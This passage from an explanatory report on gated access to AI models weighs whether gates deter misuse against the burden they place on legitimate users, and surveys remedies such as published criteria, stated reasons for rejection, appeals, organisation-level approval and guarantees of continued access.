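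It is still plausible that restrictions push users to other models, and this could matter a lot if those models are capable but have weak safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, published in July 2026. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards.

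### Does a small obstacle deter misuse?

The usual reply is that even a weak gate discourages careless people. Someone who wants to make an offensive chatbot as a joke may give up when a form asks for their employer. Solaiman similarly holds that an imperfect gate is still a barrier.

This argument seems reasonable, but no study appears to have compared misuse of a model before and after its developer added a gate. The waits and refusals that Liu and colleagues describe suggest that gates stop some people, but those people said they wanted the model for ordinary work. Their reports are therefore evidence that gates burden legitimate users, not that they reduce misuse.

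In both forum threads about refused Llama requests, someone mentioned other ways to get a model. If honest users can find an ungated copy that way, careless users can too. Gating therefore deters careless users most when a model has no ungated copies or close substitutes, which is also when a refusal hurts legitimate users most.

If 10,000 people apply for a model and 20 of them intend harm, a gate that stops half of those 20 and 5% of everyone else would turn away 10 harmful applicants and 499 legitimate ones. Turning away about 50 legitimate applicants for each harmful one is not worthwhile for a chatbot with a dozen free equivalents, but it could be for a model that would help someone make a dangerous virus. Without real figures for either group, a developer has to guess whether its own gate is worthwhile.

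### Remedies

Several remedies already exist, though few developers combine them.

Published criteria save ineligible people the trouble of applying. DeepMind, for example, states which organisations may use AlphaFold 3's weights and how soon it hopes to reply. Google keeps full discretion, so it can still refuse an applicant who meets the criteria.

Giving rejected applicants a reason would help with mistakes like those at the Shah Lab. Hugging Face's API already accepts a reason, so the missing step was showing it to the applicant. The model's publisher may not want to reveal exactly how it screens for sanctions or fraud, but it could at least tell applicants whether their form was incomplete or it can't legally serve them.

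Appeals are mostly informal. An author can reset a rejected request, but the applicant first has to get the author's attention. Users on the forum suggested posting on the model's discussion page, as the SAM 3 applicant did. A private appeal to a second reviewer would protect the applicant's details and might catch inconsistent decisions.

Organisation-level approval would be the most helpful change for the laboratory with fifteen researchers. If each model's author approved the laboratory once, it would need eight requests instead of 120, and it could add or remove its own members. The US government took this approach with its list of organisations for Mythos 5. Each author would have to trust the laboratory to keep its member list up to date. Hugging Face doesn't offer this kind of approval for outside organisations.

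Customers of hosted models need protection against suddenly losing access as well as being refused it. Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that customers should plan for a second model in the contract. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware and keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee from the developer alone would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the order. An effective guarantee would have to come from the US government or cover something the developer can still provide during a shutdown, such as a refund and a tested replacement.
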